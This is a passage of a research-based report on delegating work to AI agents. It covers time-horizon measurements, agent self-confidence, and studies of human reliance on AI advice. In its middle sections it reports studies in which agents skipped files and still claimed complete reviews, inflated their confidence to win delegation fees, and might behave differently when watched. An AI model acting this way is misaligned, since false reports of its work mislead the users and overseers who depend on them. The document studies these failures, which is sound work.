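Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

METR released its newest measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Such figures can be very uncertain. Earlier in the year, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

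Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for the model were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long. If that ratio also held for a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours. The constant-hazard model would give about 13 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So the manager can't use a METR figure to answer the question about 95.2%.

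A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could safely rely on the agent for the first third only if they could identify those tasks in advance.

### Why estimates for long tasks are uncertain

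Cotra, who works at METR, gives two reasons for the wide interval around Opus 4.6. First, the test had few very long tasks, and the completion times for many of those were estimates because nobody had been timed doing them. Second, the model completed nearly every task, so the results gave little information about how long tasks would have to be before it started failing. In May 2026 METR labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

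The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating them as exact, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

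Results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten, because METR's curve treats every task as typically difficult for its length. Some two-hour tasks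 are much harder than others, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. If that is right, someone who delegates tasks without sorting them by difficulty should expect 80% success only on tasks far shorter than METR's 80% horizons.

The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This helps with forecasting, but someone deciding today whether to delegate a two-day job needs to know the horizon.

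### Results on open-ended work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Its November update included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

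The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary commercial work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from real paid freelance projects, and it measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. METR's measurements show that agents have improved quickly since then, so that figure probably understates what they can do now.

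Employers have tried similar comparisons on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from a separate index of AI capability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and it is in the same direction as METR's own results on messy tasks.

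### Asking an agent how sure it is

A user who can't test an agent might ask it whether it will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of their own success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes across several files. For each of three models, one agent wrote the fixes, and a second agent inspected each fix and estimated the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of its fixes worked. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. If delegating a task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%, a user who believed these estimates would delegate to all three models and be worse off on average with each.

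The agents' confidence estimates hardly separated working fixes from failed ones. If a user picked one of each at random, the working fix had the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Rescaling can correct consistent overconfidence, and it removed nearly all of the calibration error in the GPT model's estimates. But the user would then see a figure near 35%, the model's average success rate, for almost every fix.

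Agents that made their estimates before any work began, with less information, did slightly better at this in all three cases, although the differences were too small to rule out chance. One possible reason is that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs reduced the share of failed fixes that got an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. A second opinion from another company's model would have helped less. Before starting, all three models made the same forecast for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those forecasts were right.

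All three models date from late 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved since. But the problem still appears in newer tests in other settings. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models carry out household tasks in simulated homes and report their progress along the way. The researchers sometimes undid part of the work, for example by moving an object, without sending an error message. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed setbacks. They also overestimated their progress more in the later stages of a task. Their confidence gave some indication of which judgements were right, so low confidence is still a good reason to check.

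### Reports of work an agent did not do

When an agent finishes a long job, its closing report is often all that the user reads. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true by comparing them with the agents' logs. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
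- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)

The third closely resembles the manager's payments review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a function that checks permission for only the first account in a batch. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them to report what the review had covered. Every set of files was small enough for each proprietary model to take in at once, so those agents could read everything.

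Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code. That made 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

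Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either described the review as complete or did not mention the skipped files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within a model family, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete work than the weaker ones.

Of the 988 reports that mentioned no gaps, 37% came from runs that had opened every file. Together, the 988 reports missed 45% of the planted defects. A manager who sees only such a report therefore learns very little about whether the software is safe to launch.

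Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. The false claims did not necessarily cause the misses, and some of the difference may reflect which tasks the agents found hard. Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed the most, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where defects were harder to spot. Whether agents had read the relevant lines explains more of the difference, since they reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all of those lines and 1.8% when they had not.

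The measure of reading is very lenient. A file counts as opened if the agent's tool results include even one line found in no other file, including through a keyword search. Only 19.3% of runs read all of these unique lines, and 17.8% of the runs that "opened every file" read less than half of them. The 67.9% figure is therefore a minimum for incomplete reading. The lenient measure also helps avoid unfair accusations of overclaiming, since an agent that skims every file and claims a full review isn't counted as overclaiming.

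A computer counted the files, but an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs by whether their reports disclosed, hid or denied the gap. The 80.4% rate depends on the judge's classifications, but it would still be 72% if one in ten of the reports classed as misleading were not. Anthropic developed both the judge and three of the tested models, so the judge might have been lenient with those models. But the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models. Comparisons between companies are therefore less reliable than the overall result.

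The researchers also chose large, complicated sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The rates apply to demanding reviews, so they are not evidence that two thirds of all agent work is incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or banned subagents, which are extra agents that the main one starts and directs. Subagents raised the share of runs that opened every file from 43% to 68%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. The user is still better off overall, because misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 31%.

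Agents can also miss a defect in text they have read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the bad step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In those runs, the model reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look successful if the people or programs grading them can't see what the agent did. OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem in earlier models by rewarding admissions of failure, but the GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

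### When confidence wins the job

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that, unlike those in OverclaimBench, can gain by sounding sure. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence to the user. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and learns how good the agent is only by delegating.

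Honest reporting provably can't be stable in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed the agent was always honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. The agent would then bluff on hard tasks, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation.

They then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success, so an honest misjudgement of its chances could not explain any overconfidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

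An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the user. A success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 4, and delegating it costs a fee of 1, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of the tasks are of each kind. If the agent were honest, a high-confidence report would mean a 90% chance of success, and she should delegate. At the bluffing rates in the experiment, the same report means a 68% chance, so she should do every task herself, including the easy ones.

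Being more sceptical doesn't help the user much, because she can no longer tell from the model's report which tasks are easy. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's bluffing eliminates 68% of what a trusting user could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss.

The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It was right 73% of the time and overconfident by about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game. Inside the game, it was overconfident by 19 points. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside.

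The experiment shows that a model with an accurate estimate of its own ability may still report a different one, so better calibration in a neutral test isn't enough to make its reports reliable. It doesn't show that commercial agents behave this way, because the user was simulated and the fee gave the model an explicit reason to exaggerate.

### What the tests leave out

Tests like τ-bench capture the scope of real work much better than its stakes, since no customer loses money when an agent issues a wrong refund in a test. They are also usually too small to find rare disasters. Repeating the 26 sound airline tasks five times gives 130 runs per model. By the rule of three, a model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still commit them in about 2.3% of runs, and repeats of the same tasks provide less evidence because they are not fully independent. Agents may also behave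 differently when they suspect a test. Smyth and colleagues point out that if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the rates in OverclaimBench are too low.

Researchers can test only the unusual conditions they think of. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail and rearranged data, and most agents handled the changes, but the study excluded deliberate attacks. A bank's system might return wrong figures that look normal, which are harder to notice than an error message. The operators Bainbridge described had to step in when something unusual had happened, and a good average score on ordinary tasks is least informative about those situations.

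In most of these tests, the agent also works alone. A real user might stop a run that is going wrong, or supply background that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. Rabanser and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough when a person reviews the work, but unacceptable when the agent acts alone. A test score can therefore understate how well the agent will do for a developer who knows the payments code and corrects the agent as it works. But when a manager launches because the agent falsely reported a "complete review", nobody corrects the agent's mistakes, and the loss can be much larger than any the test measured.

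## Experiments on accepting AI advice as stakes rise

How much an AI system helps or harms people depends on whether they accept its correct answers and catch its mistakes. To test this, researchers usually ask a person a question, show them an AI system's answer, and then ask again. The researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether each change of mind was an improvement, and they often script the AI to be wrong a fixed number of times. The person's first answer shows whether they switched to the AI's answer or already agreed with it.

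These experiments test how people judge advice on one question at a time. When an AI tells a manager that forty thousand lines of code are "ready", the manager has no first answer of their own to compare with that verdict. The next section covers this kind of delegation.

### Two error rates

In these experiments, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In an invented example, a developer who can read the payments code judges whether each function is safe, and an AI reviewer disagrees about 200 of them.

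| | Developer switches | Developer keeps first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| AI is wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The over-reliance rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, and the under-reliance rate is 30/120, or 25%. The developer makes 30 errors of each kind, so dividing both by all 200 disagreements would give 15% each and hide the difference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework that some researchers use to measure successes instead. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt after an incorrect first answer (75% here), and relative self-reliance is the share of incorrect advice they resist after a correct one (62.5%).

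The measured rate of switching to wrong AI advice depends on which trials are counted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice and could change their answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). But the advice was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could make this mistake in them. When only the trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

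Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance by far the more common error, but that figure is probably much too high. The 516 trials nearly match the number of easier trials in which cadets saw any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44%), so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

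### Relying too often, or on the wrong questions

Even correct error rates can be hard to interpret. When a person with AI advice scores lower than the AI alone, the person seems to be relying on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as

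γ = P(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

In the table above, the developer follows the AI in 120 of 200 disagreements, so γ is 60%. To find the best possible level, suppose 100 of the disagreements concern code the developer knows well, where the AI is right 30 times, and the other 100 concern unfamiliar code, where it is right 90 times. The developer follows the AI 30 times on the familiar code and 90 times on the unfamiliar code, which produces the counts in the table.

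| Way of settling the 200 disagreements | Times the AI is followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 200 | 120 |
| What the developer does | 120 | 140 |
| Best choice of 120 occasions | 120 | 152 |
| Follow the AI on unfamiliar code only | 100 | 160 |

The developer falls 20 answers short of the best result. Eight of those are reliance loss, lost by following the AI 120 times instead of 100. The other 12 are discrimination loss, lost by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that good judgement could add to the better of the two sources alone. Here that is 40 answers, so the losses are 20% and 30%. The developer's 60% reliance is over-reliance because the best level is 50%, even though the AI is right in 60% of the disagreements.

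When Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, they diagnosed a different problem from the original researchers, who had suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so making everyone a little more sceptical would hardly have helped. The main calculation compares people with an ideal judge who knows more than anyone could in practice, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

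### When people reject algorithms and when they defer

Research on algorithm aversion expanded after an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people who watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible because, as Logg and colleagues pointed out, the earlier experiment tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though others cited it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general.

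Later experiments suggest that the balance depends partly on how much people know about AI and how confident they are in themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original version of the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They estimated that people least familiar with AI changed their answer after AI advice 19% of the time. The rate peaked at 29% for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. People who got every practice question wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right. This is partly sensible, because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice. Switching is also not an error in itself, since the advice was often right.

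Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In Lee and See's terms, the radiologists' trust had poor temporal specificity, because it didn't adjust quickly enough when the system began to fail after a good start. Effects may be smaller in clinics, because the researchers designed the system to win the radiologists' trust and then fail often.

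Physicians also rely on a real language model both too little and too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with the model's help. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it in 64.6% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. The under-reliance and over-reliance rates were therefore both about 35%.

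The physicians accepted the model's answers more often when the answers came with a citation, whether or not they were right. They accepted 77% of right answers with a supporting citation and 34% without one. For wrong answers, the rates were 65% with a citation and 8% without. The researchers don't appear to have assigned citations at random, so the cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways. Still, the large rise in both rates is consistent with physicians taking a citation as a sign that an answer was correct, without checking whether it was.

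### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare studies with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

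The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for two of its tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
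| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Copying the AI on every hotel review would have scored 73%. Participants scored 69%, so they must have replaced right AI answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result fits this, since people used the AI to correct more of their own mistakes than they adopted from it. Combining humans and AI reduced performance on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). The estimated effect on creating content was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

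The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Since they included only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models are probably well behind today's best.

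These averages leave out the cost of each error, which matters to a company deciding whether a person should have the final say. Suppose a developer wrongly overrules the AI on five safe functions and correctly overrules it on one that would charge customers twice. The developer has lowered the combined accuracy but probably saved the company money. The averages do show that giving a person the final say isn't automatically safer, especially as AI systems outperform people at more tasks.

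### Confidence as a guide

People could choose better if they knew which answers the AI was likely to get wrong. A language model's internal probabilities contain some of this information, but its written answers don't always include it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three models' confidence in their own answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People's confidence matched accuracy less closely than the models' did (a calibration gap) and was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (a discrimination gap). Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the style of the explanations to the model's confidence.

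Showing an AI's confidence helps only if it is a good guide to whether the advice is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with scripted AI advice that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high and wrong advice low. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, the label was medium.

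Advice with helpful labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with only 2 for advice with misleading labels. Fregosi and colleagues measured errors in odds rather than rates. By that measure, the tendency to follow wrong advice was about three times as high with misleading labels (0.46 against 0.14), and the tendency to reject right advice was almost twelve times as high (6.29 against 0.54). Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, because everyone saw the same ones in the same order with the same labels. But participants had no way to know which labels were misleading, and a label is most persuasive to someone who can't solve the puzzle. The coding agents in the previous section gave estimates that barely separated working fixes from failed ones, so showing those estimates to users would help them little and might mislead them.

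### What higher stakes should change

Higher stakes alone don't make a person's answer better than an AI's. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 60% chance, the AI's answer is the better choice whether a mistake costs $1 or $1 million. The main exception is when one kind of mistake costs much more than the other, as in the payments review. But checking becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, because each mistake it catches would have done more harm.

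People might react to higher stakes in two ways. They may check the AI's advice more carefully and get better at telling right advice from wrong, which reduces discrimination loss. Or they may become averse to the AI and follow it less often regardless of its quality, which lowers the reliance level and can make the result worse.

### Choosing between an algorithm and an expert

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of stakes in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 students to imagine running a business and choose either an algorithm or human experts to provide its service. Each student saw one of six services. Three could have serious consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), and three were more trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).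 For every service, the students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they earned an extra €4 if the service succeeded.

Students chose the algorithm less often when the consequences were serious, although the researchers had expected serious consequences to make them think harder and choose it more often. For the trivial services, 51 of 72 students (70.8%) chose the algorithm, compared with 36 of 71 (50.7%) for the serious ones. If the consequences were real, this pattern would be harmful, because choosing the less reliable option does more damage when the stakes are higher. Across 1,000 scans, the experts would get about 100 more wrong than the algorithm.

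The difference of 20 percentage points is statistically significant, but with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 36 points. The services also differ in more than their stakes. A student might object on principle to software assessing criminal cases, however well it performs. The students also rated the gravity of choosing recipes, one of the "trivial" services, at 7.9 out of 10. Earlier results were mixed, as Filiz and colleagues acknowledge. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that aversion varied with the context of a decision, but Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found that the size of the consequences made no difference. In those studies, participants earned nothing extra for choosing well and had no clear evidence that the algorithm was better.

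### Simulated decisions to kill

High stakes don't always make people wary of AI. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants acted as drone operators. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one of the images was marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

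When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). In the first, initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but final answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8% of the time. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is clearly over-reliance, because people trusted a worthless adviser, but they weren't necessarily careless. Part of the problem was that they trusted themselves too little. In the first experiment, participants were only 55% confident in their first answers on average, well below their actual accuracy. In the second, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Neither experiment gave them feedback that could have corrected these impressions. Someone who thinks their own answer is little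 better than a coin toss and believes the adviser is competent has a reason to switch to the adviser's answer.

The stakes seemed to affect which answers participants gave up, because they were less likely to abandon an initial judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. That is sensible if killing civilians is worse than letting enemies go. But Holbrook and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same memory task with harmless consequences, so their experiments can't show whether the threat of killing children changed how much people deferred to the robot.

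Filiz and Holbrook's results differ partly because their participants had different alternatives to the AI's advice. The students could choose a trained human expert over the algorithm, while the drone operators had only their own unreliable memory. The type of judgement may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants received advice on a moral dilemma from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a machine could understand morality, and one called it "useful for intel". A person might therefore accept an AI's identification of a target but reject its opinion on whether to fire.

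### National security without a low-stakes comparison

The nine-country aircraft experiment is much larger, but it doesn't isolate stakes either, because every participant had the same military task. Horowitz and Kahn suggest adding a non-military version. They varied the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser. After AI advice, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still being tested.

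The West Point cadets responded more strongly to the description than the comparable public did. Averaged across AI and human advisers, the cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Someone with calibrated trust would respond to evidence about reliability as the cadets did, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice and took part in 2025, three years after the public. No lives were at risk in either group, so the results can't show how officers would behave when lives are at risk.

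### How far imagined stakes can go

In these experiments, higher stakes made people more averse to an algorithm when the alternative was a human expert, and grave stakes didn't stop people from deferring to a robot when they were unsure of themselves. Participants showed little sign of taking greater care, but they had few ways to do so. Filiz's students already knew the success rates of both the algorithm and the expert, so they had nothing to investigate. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, but they couldn't see the markings again. Outside a laboratory, people facing a large loss can often get a second opinion, run another test or delay the decision.

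Imagined stakes can show what people think is appropriate, and perhaps how they first react, but they can't reproduce the fear of hurting someone or of having to explain a mistake to a patient's family or an employer. Such pressures could make people check more thoroughly or follow whichever source is easier to defend afterwards. In Filiz's experiment, choosing the human expert cost a student the same €0.40 on average whether the service was reading MRI scans or choosing recipes.

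A better test would keep the questions and the advice the same, randomly vary how much money participants could lose, and let them pay to check the advice. If participants paid for more checks as the possible loss grew, and their over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, higher stakes would be making them more careful. If they instead followed the AI less often, whether or not it was right, the stakes would be making them averse to AI advice. Even then, the largest loss researchers could ethically impose would be far smaller than the harm from a missed cancer or a faulty payments system.

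## Experiments on handing over whole tasks

A developer judging an AI reviewer's answer about one function has the function on the screen and has already formed a view of it. The manager who delegates the whole payments review sees only a one-page report, which leaves out nearly every choice the agent made, such as which files it opened and what it assumed when the code was ambiguous. If the agent misunderstood early on how refunds work, twenty later conclusions that look reasonable may depend on that mistake, and finding it can take as long as doing the review.

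People who judge single answers well may judge whole projects badly. They could also judge projects better than single answers, because they often have hours to think instead of seconds and can ask the agent to explain a choice or run another test. Only studies of delegation itself can show which is true, and there are far fewer of these than studies of single answers.

### Guessing from small tasks to large ones

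People usually decide whether to delegate a big task before they have seen the system do one, so they guess from smaller tasks it has done. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, made an early attempt to measure these guesses. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tests in subjects from law to arithmetic.

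For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the new estimate could be less accurate. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track players swapping positions in a football match, people grew more confident that it would get an almost identical question right, but it answered that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. In the scoring rule they used, a correct answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where b is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer and α is how much more a failure matters than a success. A person with these priorities should use the model only when b is above α/(1 + α), which is the break-even point for delegating a task, with α equal to L/G.

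Of all the models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the break-even point was 50% and worst when it was 99%. At 99%, its score was 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when errors are costly.

The difference between models is tiny, though. At a 99% break-even point, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people gave GPT-4, on average, about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The score doesn't reflect that GPT-4 failed fewer questions, so a user might still lose less by relying on it. The more useful result is that people gave every model a better than even chance on questions it went on to fail. This is still an estimate, because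 the researchers predicted people's expectations with a small language model trained on the survey answers.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people's opinion of an AI system carries over from one type of task to another. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant for ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and images, with the three tasks in random order. They set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the assistant without first seeing its answer. They then learned the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

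Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because participants knew it was the same assistant, and a system that does well at one task may be better at others too. But carry-over is risky when a system's strengths are uneven, as they were here.

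Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, requires. For example, if someone believes the assistant is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from four earlier answers, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 72%. A change half that size would lower it only to about 81%.

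Together, these habits could change whether the manager delegates the payments review. Suppose a run of good grammar corrections raises the manager's estimate for grammar from 60% to 90%. A carry-over of 3 points in 10 would add 9 points to the estimate for the payments review. That could take it from 88% to 97%, above the 95.2% break-even point for delegating. This example goes further than the evidence, because all three tasks in the experiment used short questions with immediate feedback, and the experiment tested carry-over between subjects, not from small tasks to large ones. After a real code review, the manager might wait months to learn whether the verdict was right, with little to update on in the meantime.

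### Approving a plan before the agent acts

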